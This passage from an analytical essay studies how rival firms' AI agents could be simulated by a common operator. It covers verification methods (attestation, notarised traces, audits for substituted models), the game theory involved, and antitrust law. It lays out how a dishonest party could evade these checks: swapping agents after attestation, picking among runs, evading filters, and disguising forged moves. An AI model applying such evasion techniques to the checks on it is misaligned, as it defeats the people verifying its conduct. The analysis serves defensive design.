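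The theory assumes that the agent simulated is the agent that acts. Kovarik and colleagues assume that running a copy of an agent's computation simulates the agent faithfully, and their procedure uses the same program at every level. In an online forum discussion about conflict between advanced AIs, one reader asked how either side would know that it had received a true copy. The reply was that such AIs might find a way to tell, but might also find new ways to deceive each other. Another reader added that an agent could hand over its own genuine code and still be a modified copy of a stronger agent kept elsewhere.

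### What has to match

Kovarik and colleagues suggest treating a language model as a program whose output depends on its architecture, weights, initial prompt and sampling settings. An agent that does practical work also has tools, a memory and code that connects the parts. A change to any of these could turn a cooperator into a defector, so the operator needs a hash of each.

| Part | What to fingerprint | Main difficulty |
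|---|---|---|
| Weights | The file of numbers the model learned in training | The model's provider may not let anyone see the file |
| Instructions | All the text the model receives before it acts | A later message can change them |
| Sampling settings | A list of settings such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are | A provider can ignore the settings |
| Tools | The code of local tools and the addresses of remote ones | A remote service can change its replies |
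| Memory | A snapshot of everything the agent has stored | Ordinary use changes it |
| Connecting code | The program that passes text between the model and its tools | Developers update it often |

A further hash of the whole list identifies the agent. Correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions would change that hash as much as adding an order to defect. This strictness is probably right, because nobody can reliably tell from the text of a change whether it will affect the agent's behaviour.

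Memory causes the most difficulty because an agent that learns from every customer conversation stops matching its fingerprint after the next one. The principal therefore has to freeze the agent from when it is copied until it acts, or set aside a separate copy for the encounter.

A fingerprint identifies files, so company A could keep the approved files on a disk while another program chooses the moves. Someone has to check that the fingerprinted agent produced a move before the move takes effect. The operator could collect both agents' moves, with evidence of what produced each one, and release them only if both pass the check.

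### Let the operator run the real agent

The simplest remedy is for the operator to run the real agents too, on the same machine and from the same files, as Cecile already does in the donation example. This adds no work, since the real play has to be run anyway, and the principals need no proof beyond what already led them to trust the operator.

This arrangement works when the operator can deliver the move itself, such as a payment or an order to an exchange. The fishing companies' agents only produce a number, which each company still has to pass on to its captains. An agent that works for a whole season would also have to keep all its live connections on the operator's machine for months, and few companies would accept that.

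### Attest the code that runs

A principal can instead run its agent in its own enclave and send the other side a signed statement from the hardware about which code produced the move. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system of this kind for a related problem, which is that people who use someone else's AI agent can't tell whether its developer applies the safeguards it advertises.

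The system starts a public wrapper program in an enclave on Amazon's cloud, and the hardware records the wrapper's hash. The wrapper then loads the developer's private agent and passes every answer through the safeguard. Each attestation covers the wrapper, the user's question and the answer. In simulated attacks, checking the attestation caught every attempt to change a line of the safeguard, a byte of the attestation or the text of the answer. The enclave made the agent and the safeguard 25% to 38% slower, and each attestation took another tenth of a second. The server cost 18.5 times as much as an ordinary one, but still only 19 cents an hour.

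This design is a problem for joint simulation because a developer can replace the agent without changing the attestation. The wrapper loads the agent after the hardware has recorded the hash. Jin and colleagues chose this arrangement to keep the agent private. The wrapper could hash the agent when loading it and include that hash in the signed statement, which would identify the agent without revealing it. But their agent called GPT-5.1 through an API, so the enclave never held the model's weights and could not have hashed them.

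Two principals could attest a safeguard instead of the agent, for example a filter that blocks any defection after a clean record, but filters make mistakes. One filter that Jin and colleagues used caught only 54% of unsafe content, and a developer who has a filter's code can practise getting round it. If a filter could reliably recognise defection, it would enforce cooperation by itself and the principals would not need a simulation.

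### Prove what the agent did

Many agents consist of a small program that calls a model on another company's servers. Whoever hosts the program can change the model's inputs and outputs. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that some developers have impersonated their own supposedly autonomous agents for money, and that others allegedly manipulated an agent's output to advertise cryptocurrency tokens or approve salary payments.

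The proposed remedy begins with an Agent Identity Document. It names the model and each tool, gives hashes of the code that writes requests and reads replies, and states how to verify each part. The document's hash is the agent's identity. The host then supplies an execution trace, a step-by-step record of the model's answers and tool calls, with a proof for each step.

For calls to a remote model, a notary supplies the proof. The host and the notary set up the encrypted connection to the model's provider together, so that neither can complete it alone. The provider does not have to change anything. Only the host can read the conversation. At the end, the notary signs a commitment to the conversation, and the host can show selected parts to others while hiding its passwords and private instructions.

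The time a notary adds depends more on the length of the conversation than on the size of the model. A call to GPT-4o took 2.2 seconds directly and 3.3 seconds with a notary. By the 32nd message, the call with a notary took 7.3 seconds, because each request repeats the whole conversation so far. Grigor and colleagues also built a trading agent that attaches a trace to every decision, and each decision took about 5.8 seconds.

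The traces don't prevent every form of cheating by a dishonest principal. The scheme assumes the model's provider is honest, so it can't detect a provider that serves a different model under the same name. It also doesn't prove that a trace is recent, so a host could present an old one. The operator could prevent this by putting a new random number in the agent's input, as long as it did the same at every level of simulation.

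A host can also run the agent many times and show only the run it prefers. If an agent defects at random in 1% of its runs, a host that runs it 300 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one defection, and the trace of that run will be genuine. To prevent this, the principals would have to agree beforehand on the random numbers for the real run, or on a way to count the runs.

| Remedy | Extra time | Whom the other side must trust | What a dishonest principal can still do |
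|---|---|---|---|
| Operator runs the real agent | None | The operator | Ignore the agent's move and act for itself |
| Attested execution | 25–38% in Jin and colleagues' test | The hardware's maker and whoever has access to the machine | The same, or change any part the attestation leaves out |
| Execution trace with a notary | 15–80% for a first message, about two to eight times the direct time by the 32nd | The notary and the model's provider | The same, or choose among several genuine runs |

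Zero-knowledge proofs of the model's whole computation would remove the need to trust its provider, but Grigor and colleagues estimate that such proofs multiply the running time by 100 to 10,000. For agents that make payments or place orders, I think the operator should run the real agent. Attestation is better when a principal holds the model's weights and needs to keep the agent on its own premises.

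### Catching a switched model from its answers

Customers of AI companies face a similar problem, because a provider can charge for one model and answer with a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider might hide the substitution, for instance by switching between the two models at random or by recognising test questions and using the advertised model for those.

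Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, detect such mixing from the text alone. The auditor needs its own copy of the advertised model to score how surprising each answer is. Honest providers use different settings, which shift all the scores together, so the method first fits a single temperature to the whole batch. It then counts the answers whose scores are still more than three standard deviations above what is expected. It treats more than five to eight such answers in 200 as evidence of substitution, with the exact threshold depending on the model and settings.

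The audit wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When a substitute model wrote 10% of the answers, the audit detected it with 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents in total, at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test conditions. But the audit almost always missed one deployment of the advertised model's immediate predecessor when the answers were of normal length. Even when that deployment wrote a quarter of 400 answers, the audit detected it only 7% of the time.

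This kind of audit suits a company that uses the same agent in hundreds of encounters. It can't protect company B in a single fishing season because, as Mei and colleagues say, no single answer reveals the substitution. Company A also knows which encounter is real, so it could answer every audit with the honest agent.

New instructions are even harder to catch than a new model. When a service added its own system prompt, the audit flagged it 79% of the time with short answers and 99% with long ones, because the prompt changed the general style of the answers. But an instruction to defect only against company B would leave all other answers unchanged.

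### Why a true copy can give a different answer

Even an exact copy doesn't always repeat the original's answer. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and usually draws one at random. Using the same random numbers should produce the same draw, and developers can also remove the randomness by having the model always take the most likely token. But *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one large Qwen model on the same input, without any random draws, produced 80 different answers.

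The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds to 100, adds the other 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, adds 100 and rounds 100.8 to 101. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a difference like this can decide which one the model writes, and everything after it may differ.

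Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that a GPU repeating the same multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same result every time. But a server processes many customers' requests in one batch, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the size of the batch determines how the GPU divides up its sums, which can change the order of the additions. An agent's answer can therefore depend on how many other customers are using the same model at that moment.

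The hardware can also affect an agent's answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, and found that answers varied between them even without random sampling. Calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones removed nearly all the variation, but 32-bit numbers take twice the memory.

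Thinking Machines Lab wrote replacement routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts their overhead at about 62%, and at about 34% after the developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, improved them. The slowdown can be greater on a busy server. In an example from *LLM-42* (2026), a server handling 11 requests produced 931 tokens a second, but only about 415 if one of the 11 had to be exactly repeatable. *LLM-42* therefore proposes checking only the requests that must be repeatable, and redoing them where necessary.

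An operator can avoid most of this cost by reserving a machine for the agents and keeping the batch size fixed, since it runs only a few agents at a time. An auditor who later reruns the stored copies should use the same type of machine and the same batch size, or honest runs may look forged.

The theory of joint simulation still holds with rounding, because it already treats each level as a separate draw. But rounding can cause accidental defections, and these add up. Suppose each agent defects by accident once in 1,000 plays. At a simulation probability (p) of 0.9, about 2% of encounters would have a defection in the record before the real agents move. At p = 0.99, about one in six would, and grim trigger would end cooperation in each of them. Agents in deep simulations therefore need a more forgiving policy, even though it lets a deliberate defector get away with slightly more.

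Larger differences between hosts are more serious. Karvonen and colleagues mention tests of companies that serve the open model Kimi K2, in which some matched a reference version only 61% to 72% on how the model called its tools. They also cite a fault at Anthropic that sometimes made its models insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and went unnoticed for weeks. An honest principal could therefore unknowingly send a different agent from the one it submitted.

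### Checking the real move against the copy

Karvonen and colleagues offer a check that tolerates rounding differences. The host and the verifier agree on the random numbers in advance. The verifier then runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and checks whether the same random numbers would have produced each token. Honest hosts and verifiers agreed on more than 98% of tokens. Within 300 tokens, the method could distinguish the full model almost perfectly from a version compressed to 4-bit numbers. The check is quick because a model typically processes a finished text three to five times as fast as it generates one.

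An operator is well placed to use this method because it already has a copy of each agent. It would have to choose the random numbers itself, since otherwise company A could search for a set that makes its agent fish heavily. The decisive part of the answer may be a single word, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that one token usually provides too little evidence for a verdict. But a forged word gets a very high score if the copy would almost never have chosen it, so company A could pass off a forged move as a rounding difference only if its agent had been almost evenly divided between fishing lightly and heavily.

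Other methods compare the model's internal activity instead of its choice of words. They need only a few tokens, but they can't show who wrote those tokens. Company A could write "fish heavily" itself, run the cooperative agent's model over those words and submit the resulting activity, which would pass the check.

### When an agent randomises on purpose

A principal could also submit a true copy of an agent that defects only some of the time. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues, 2025) studies how much it helps to simulate such an agent when the simulation reveals only the agent's probability of defecting. It considers one-sided simulation, in which one player can give up some of its payoff to examine the other's agent.

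In the main example, a borrower's agent asks a lender for $100,000. If the lender agrees and the agent cooperates, each side earns $20,000. If the agent defects, it keeps the $100,000 and the lender loses it. If the lender refuses, neither side gets anything. Without simulation, the agent would always defect, so the lender refuses.

Suppose the lender can pay $2,000 to simulate the agent and learn exactly what it will do. In equilibrium, the borrower submits a cooperative agent 98% of the time and a defector the other 2%. The lender pays for the simulation in 80% of cases and lends without checking in the other 20%. On average, the lender earns $17,600 and the borrower earns $20,000, so both gain.

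Suppose instead that the $2,000 reveals only the probability c that the agent will cooperate. Lending then earns the lender an average, in thousands of dollars, of

20c − 100(1 − c) = 120c − 100,

which is positive whenever c is above 83.3%. Once the lender has paid for the simulation, that money is gone whatever it decides, so it will lend to any agent above this level. The borrower therefore has no reason to submit an agent that always cooperates. An agent that cooperates just over 83.3% of the time still gets the loan and earns an average of about $33,300 instead of $20,000. But the lender now earns almost nothing from lending and can't recover the $2,000. It stops simulating, and if it lent without checking, the borrower would send an agent that always defects. The only equilibrium is again for the lender to refuse.

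The same paper proves that learning the odds cannot help both players in any game where the simulated player sees the other's choice before acting, provided the simulated player never picks a response when another would be better for both. It can help both in other games. Suppose the lender can also trust the agent partially, without the agent knowing. Under partial trust, cooperation earns each side $10,000, and defection moves $25,000 from the lender to the borrower. Full trust is worthwhile only if c is at least 88.2%, so the borrower has to offer that much to get it. At 88.2%, the lender expects about $5,900 before the cost of simulating. In the equilibrium, which includes an agent that always defects 8% of the time, the lender averages about $3,400 and the borrower about $17,200.

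Learning the exact move can even do harm. If the borrower protects its profits with a randomly generated password, a lender that could predict every random choice could also predict the password and steal the money, so the borrower would refuse to cooperate.

Recursive joint simulation protects against random defection better than a single estimate of how likely an agent is to defect, because the other agent responds to every defection in the record. In the fishing example with p = 0.9, an agent that defects at random in a tenth of its plays earns about $1.15 million on average against grim trigger, compared with $2 million for one that always cooperates. The principals would lose this protection if, to save computing time, they replaced the recursion with a report that an agent had cooperated in, say, 95% of its tests.

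### What no copy captures

Company A can also leave its agent unaltered and overrule its decision. For example, the operator could copy the right agent and the real agent could order a small catch with a valid trace, but a manager could then phone the captains with a different order. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their system, which proves that an output is genuine but does not make an agent independent of its host.

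A bank or an exchange can close this gap by refusing any instruction that lacks a valid trace, but nobody can block a company's orders to its own ships in this way. Principals also have good reason to keep the power to intervene, since their agents may make serious mistakes. The companies could agree that a manager may override the agent's order only to reduce the catch. Each side could then stop a faulty agent without harming the other, though someone would still have to enforce the rule.

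Updates and rewritten instructions are easier to deal with because both change the fingerprint, so the two sides can agree that any change cancels the record and requires a new simulation. Freezing the agents does little harm in an encounter that lasts two hours, but if they have to direct the fleets for a whole season, a freeze would block security fixes and keep them from learning from the weather or the market. Repeating the simulation after each change allows a familiar form of cheating, since a company that dislikes a record could make a trivial change to get another.

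Cooperation can still be the best choice when there is some doubt about whether the simulated agent is the one that acts. Suppose company B thinks there is a probability r that company A will overrule its agent and fish heavily. Company B's agent then does best to cooperate if p is at least 1/(2(1 − r)). At r = 10%, this threshold is 0.56 instead of 0.5, and company B expects $1.8 million instead of $2 million. If r exceeds 50%, company B would do better without the joint simulation.

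However, r depends on what company A stands to lose. Overruling its agent earns the company an extra $1 million, so it will always do so if it risks nothing. If inspectors at the harbour would notice three times out of four, a penalty above about $1.33 million would deter it. But companies that can inspect each other's catch and collect a penalty could use an ordinary contract instead of a simulation.

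## Whether rivals would take part and whether the law would allow it

Even if no contract would work and the operator can guarantee everything the theory requires, the principals still have to agree to take part. Kovarik and colleagues predict that they will agree only if they all expect to gain. In some games, the folk theorem allows outcomes worse than the players would get without joint simulation. But each principal has to hand its decision to an agent that the operator can copy, which is unlikely to happen without that principal's consent.

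The principals have to give this consent before the first run. If the agents had to approve each further simulation, they would decide before knowing how many simulations lay below them. The same agent would then face the same choice several times, unable to tell the occasions apart. Kovarik and colleagues note that this would bring back the ambiguity about beliefs that their procedure otherwise avoids.

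The prediction is reasonable, but it only compares each player's payoff with the status quo. One player may gain very little, a stronger player may be able to change the status quo, and people outside the game have no say.

### Accepting a betrayal every tenth time

Grim trigger can support extortion as well as fairness. In Kovarik and colleagues' example, one agent must accept the other's defection whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. They give no figures, but these can be taken from the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used so far.

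Company A's agent defects when the record shows 0, 10, 20 or any other multiple of ten plays, and otherwise cooperates. Company B's agent has to cooperate every time. If either departs from this pattern, both defect from then on. When A defects at every multiple of n, the chance that the real encounter is one of those occasions is

(1 − p) / (1 − pⁿ).

At a simulation probability (p) of 0.9 and n = 10, this is about 15%. In those cases, A gets 3 instead of 2, and B gets 0 instead of 2.

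B's agent still does best to cooperate, even when it sees ten plays and knows that A is about to defect. It would get 1 for certain if it defected too. If it cooperates, it gets 0 if it is real, but preserves the arrangement for the levels above if it is a copy. Cooperating is worth 1.69 on average.

| A's agent defects | Chance that it defects in reality (p = 0.9) | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|---|
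| Never | 0% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Every tenth time | 15% | 2.15 | 1.69 |
| Every fifth time | 24% | 2.24 | 1.51 |
| Every third time | 37% | 2.37 | 1.26 |
| Every second time | 53% | 2.53 | 0.95 |

B would reject only the last arrangement, because it can get 1 by always defecting. A higher p would not change this. In the others, B expects at least as much as it would get without joint simulation, so they all satisfy Kovarik and colleagues' condition. These are averages, however, and because only one play counts, B ends up with nothing in 37% of encounters if A defects every third time.

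### Who picks the equilibrium

The principals have to bargain over these arrangements beforehand or guess what the other will submit, because the procedure doesn't choose among them. A wrong guess greatly reduces their payoffs. Suppose A submits the policy of defecting every third time, and B submits an ordinary grim trigger. If there are no simulations, A gets 3 and B gets 0. If there is exactly one, B's agent punishes the defection it has seen while A's agent still expects cooperation, so B gets 3 and A gets 0. With two or more simulations, both defect. A's expected payoff is 1.11 and B's is 1.08, barely more than without joint simulation.

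A could announce its policy first and refuse to change it. If B believed the announcement, B's best reply would be to accept 1.26. But B could also announce a policy and refuse to change it. An operator could publish an even-handed arrangement as the default, so a principal that wanted better terms would have to ask for them openly.

A strong party can also make joining a condition of trade. Suppose a supermarket chain and a supplier each earn $1 million a year from their ordinary dealings. The chain announces that it will buy only from suppliers whose agents join its joint simulations, and charges them $800,000 to join. Without the chain, the supplier would earn $200,000. If it joins and the chain defects every third time, it expects to earn $1.26 million before the fee and $460,000 after it. The supplier therefore joins, although it now earns less than half of what it did before the announcement.

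The supplier gains compared with refusing, as Kovarik and colleagues predict, but the chain has made refusing worse than the old status quo. The supplier's agent could always secure $1 million by defecting in the game, so it is the fee that pushes the supplier below its old earnings. EU competition law forbids a dominant buyer to impose unfair terms, but many chains are strong enough to impose them without being legally dominant.

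Other firms may also take a refusal as a sign that the agent would have defected. Suppose suppliers' agents range evenly from 0% to 100% reliable, and a joint simulation would reveal how reliable each one is. If buyers assume that any agent whose supplier refuses is average, suppliers with agents above 50% join to show that theirs are better. The average among the rest is then 25%, so suppliers with agents above 25% join too. This continues until only the suppliers with the least reliable agents refuse.

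The process stops earlier if some suppliers have an innocent reason to refuse, such as protecting trade secrets. If a quarter of suppliers would refuse however reliable their agents were, it stops once all the others whose agents are more than 33% reliable have joined. The refusing suppliers' agents are then 33% reliable on average. A perfectly reliable agent whose supplier refused in order to protect its code would therefore be trusted no more than one that fails two times in three.

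### When only one side can look

A strong party might prefer to examine the other's agent without submitting its own. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer studied this kind of one-sided simulation in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023). They assumed that the simulation is accurate, uses some resources, and reveals the exact move the other agent will make.

The main example works like the loan in the previous section. Alice is considering letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble invest her $100,000 savings. An honest assistant would earn $25,000 for each side, but Alice expects to be cheated, so she declines.

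If Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the assistant, then in the new equilibrium Bobble submits a dishonest one 7% of the time. Alice simulates the assistant five times in six and otherwise trusts it. On average she gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000.

Lowering the price of a simulation would make Bobble cheat less often, but it wouldn't change how often Alice simulates. At $1,000, Bobble would cheat only 1% of the time, and Alice would still simulate five times in six. The old equilibrium, in which Alice expects to be cheated and doesn't simulate, would also remain possible.

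Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of this result for games in which lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation. If simulation is cheap enough, such a game has an equilibrium that is better for both players than any equilibrium without simulation. (The theorem excludes games in which the simulating player has several equally good replies that differ in value to the other player.)

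Simulation can harm both players when one relies on keeping a random choice secret, as in the password example from the previous section. In Kovařík and colleagues' version, two business partners each lose the 100 points their company would have earned them. In a joint simulation, the operator can avoid this by using fresh random numbers at every level, so that the passwords in the record differ from the real one.

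Simulation can also hurt the simulator, even if it is free and voluntary. In another of Kovařík and colleagues' games, the simulator gets 2 and the other player gets 1 without simulation. When the simulator can simulate the other player, that player can submit an agent that sticks to a less convenient move. The simulator's best response is to give way, which reverses the payoffs. In games where one side's gain is always the other's loss, simulation can only help the simulator, so the other side has no reason to allow it.

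Kovařík and colleagues therefore recommend checking each case before introducing simulation. They prove that determining whether simulation would help both players is computationally hard for games in general. The calculation is quick, however, for typical games in which simulation takes few resources.

### When customers pay for the cooperation

Joint simulation may harm people outside the game even if all the players gain. Suppose two ferry companies serve the same crossing and face the same payoffs as the fishing companies, with high fares in place of small catches. Joint simulation could help their agents cooperate, but passengers would then pay higher fares.

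Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibit agreements between competitors to fix prices, limit output or divide customers. Making such an agreement can be a crime in the United States. Both laws require some form of agreement or coordination, so two ferry companies that keep fares high only because each watches the other's published prices generally break neither law.

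Joint simulation and a repeated game have the same expected payoffs, but the law would probably treat them very differently. In a repeated game, each company can choose its fares alone and respond to what the other does in public. In a joint simulation, both companies knowingly submit their agents to a common operator and see each other's moves before either sets a real price. A court could easily find that this is an agreement. If one of the programs charges high fares only while the other does the same, its code would even be a written record of the terms.

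The operator would resemble the hub in a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, where each competitor (a spoke) deals with a common supplier, customer or adviser (the hub) instead of with its rivals. Under US law, separate dealings with the same firm are not enough to create a cartel. The plaintiff also has to show a connection among the competitors, which lawyers call the rim.

A court can infer the rim, the agreement among rivals, from circumstances. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a Texas cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, asking them to impose minimum ticket prices on rival cinemas. The letter named all eight, so each distributor knew the others had received the same request. The distributors complied, and the Supreme Court found a conspiracy without evidence that they had discussed it. An agreement between the principals in a joint simulation would be easier to infer, because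 each joins only on condition that the other does.

### Shared pricing software in late 2026

RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords, is the leading American example of a suspected algorithmic hub. The government sued it in August 2024 and later added six property managers to the suit. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), landlords supplied confidential data on leases, renewals and occupancy, which the software used to recommend rents to competing landlords. The department alleged that RealPage and the landlords broke the law both by sharing this information and by using software that aligned their pricing. Each landlord had its own agreement with RealPage, but the department argued that they all knew what the software was designed to do.

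The settlement generally bars RealPage from using competing landlords' nonpublic data to calculate rents. It can train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. RealPage must also let landlords reject its recommendations, and it must accept an outside monitor for three years. A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reports in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*.

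The settlement binds only RealPage and doesn't decide whether the software was illegal. WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active* reports that the company admitted no wrongdoing and that North Carolina is continuing its own case. Strupp's (2026) *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* reports that a court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in a separate suit by tenants. The defendants in that suit also denied wrongdoing.

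The American Antitrust Institute, which campaigns for stronger competition law, doubted that the government's terms went far enough. In its *Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026), it asked how those terms would stop RealPage from coordinating data exchange and setting common pricing rules.

A joint simulation of sellers' agents would go further than RealPage's software allegedly did. Its record would show what a competitor's agent is about to charge, and the real agents would use it when setting their own prices. The Department of Justice bases the settlement partly on the principle that firms shouldn't price using insight from competitors' confidential data, which the ferry companies' simulation would violate.

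In August 2025 a US federal appeals court rejected a claim against hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that had licensed the same pricing software. By then the plaintiffs had dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with one another, and they didn't allege that the software passed confidential data between the hotels. An operator of joint simulations couldn't rely on that decision, because its main function is to pass moves between rivals.

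At least three states have passed laws on pricing algorithms. Since January 2026, California has prohibited using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement in restraint of trade. The law defines such an algorithm as any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price or commercial term. A simulation of sellers' agents would probably fit this definition. California also prohibits coercing another firm into adopting the algorithm's recommended price, so the supermarket chain's ultimatum might count as coercion if the simulations recommended prices.

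New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers only residential rents. It applies to software that collects data from two or more landlords, processes it and recommends rents or other terms. Both the landlords who use the software and the companies that operate or license it can be liable. Connecticut also banned algorithmic rent-setting software in a housing act of November 2025, and the ban took effect in January 2026.

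The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors apply the same rules whether firms exchange sensitive information directly or through a third party, including a shared algorithm. They treat an exchange of intended prices as a restriction so serious that the authorities don't have to prove its effects. They also allow firms to reduce the risk by giving the data to an independent trustee. Using a trustee wouldn't protect the ferry companies, because the trustee would have to show their agents the result.

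EU law can also make staying silent risky. In the *Eturas* case of 2016, the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent travel agencies a message announcing a cap on discounts. The EU's highest court held that a national court could presume that agencies which knew of the message had colluded, unless they had distanced themselves from it or could rebut the presumption another way.

### Which uses would probably be lawful

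No court, statute or regulator appears to have addressed joint simulation, so the following table is an inference from the general rules.

| Use | What cooperation means | Probable legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Two private donors | Both give | Lawful |
| A buyer and a seller in a dispute | Both make concessions | Lawful, unless the settlement restricts competition with others |
| AI developers' safety testing | Both run agreed tests and report failures | Lawful if they exchange no commercial plans |
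| AI developers' release dates | Both delay a product | Uncertain |
| Fishing companies | Both limit their catch | Unlawful, unless a public authority sets or approves the limits |
| Ferry companies | Both charge high fares | Unlawful, possibly criminal |

A good purpose doesn't automatically make an agreement between competitors lawful. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an argument by an engineers' association that it had to ban competitive bidding to protect public safety. An agreement to delay AI products would reduce competition even if both developers wanted to prevent an accident. It would have a better chance under EU law if the companies could show that customers benefit and that nothing less restrictive would work. Getting government approval in advance would be safer in both the US and the EU.

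Companies can also disguise anticompetitive agreements as technical cooperation. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because German carmakers had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An operator of safety simulations would therefore need to examine what the agents are cooperating on, not only how their principals describe it. It could limit the agents' moves to test procedures and incident reports, and refuse any encounter about prices, output, customers or wages.

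### What the operator would owe

An operator that breaks its contract owes damages, but the injured principal has to prove its loss. In the fishing example, suppose the operator simulates an outdated version of company A's agent, company B's agent relies on the result, and B earns nothing instead of $2 million. The operator could argue that A might have defected anyway, or that the correct agents might have settled on a lopsided equilibrium. The contract could prevent this dispute by fixing the compensation for each type of fault in advance.

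Service companies often limit their liability to the fees they have received. If the operator had charged $50,000, B could recover at most 2.5% of its loss under such a limit, and the operator would have little financial reason to be careful.

A leak could cost more than a wrong result. American and European trade-secret law generally still protects a secret that its owner discloses under strict confidentiality terms. If the operator's staff stole an agent's code, the principal could sue them and anyone who knowingly used the code. But neither damages nor a court order can make published code secret again, and the code could be worth more than the operator's assets and insurance combined. The EU's new product liability rules cover software from December 2026, but they compensate only individuals, so a company that lost money through a faulty simulation couldn't claim under them.

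The contract also can't limit what the operator owes to people who never signed it. Under US antitrust law, each member of a price-fixing conspiracy can owe three times the customers' entire loss, with no right to make the other members pay a share. An operator that earned $50,000 from the ferry companies could therefore face a claim for several million dollars.

In the EU, a company can be liable for helping a cartel even if it sells nothing in the cartel's market. AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, organised meetings for makers of plastics additives, collected their sales data and mediated between them. The Commission fined it €348,000, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2015. A neutral operator that ran simulations for competing sellers would do similar work.

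### Would the EU's data-intermediary rules fit?

The EU already has neutrality rules for companies that help others share data. Under the Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, a data intermediary has to provide the service through a separate legal entity and can't use the data for its own purposes. Its prices can't depend on whether a customer buys its other services. It also has to keep a log, guard against abuse and tell data holders about unauthorised access. These duties would suit a joint-simulation operator well, particularly the pricing rule.

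But most operators would probably fall outside the Act. It covers services that connect an open-ended number of data holders with data users, and excludes services for a closed group. Two companies that hire an operator for one encounter look more like a closed group. An intermediary also makes data available to others, whereas an operator has to keep both agents hidden and release only a record of their moves.

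The principals could copy the useful duties into their contract. Registering under the Act wouldn't protect them from a cartel case, because the Act leaves competition law unchanged. The rules may also become weaker, since the Commission proposed in November 2025 to make registration voluntary and move the rules into another law, the Data Act.

### Rival states

Competition law is hardly an obstacle for two governments negotiating as governments. Secrecy laws are a bigger one, because officials generally can't hand a classified system to an outsider without authorisation. The governments would also have to want a joint simulation, and their announcements to date stop short of that.

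After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence". According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House gave no date for opening the channel, and it was still unclear which incidents would justify using it and what information each side would share.

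In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times reports in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Each government could describe its methods without showing the other a model. A joint simulation would be a much larger concession, because each would have to submit a working agent to a common operator.

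Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect a system for reporting incidents, but not technological cooperation or comprehensive governance of AI. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, says each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

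After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would make joint simulation harder to use in a military crisis, because an operator can copy an agent that recommends a course for a patrol ship but not the officer who decides whether to follow it. The more freely the officer can overrule the agent, the less useful the record is for predicting what the ship will do.

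Incident reporting may not be an easier place to start, because an operator can't report an accident that a government has hidden from it. Each government would like to hear about the other's accidents while concealing its own, so the two face something like a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each could submit a short program that sets the severity at which it will report an incident, much as Alice's and Bob's programs set their donations. But the operator couldn't ensure that a government followed its program, as Cecile can by making the donations herself.
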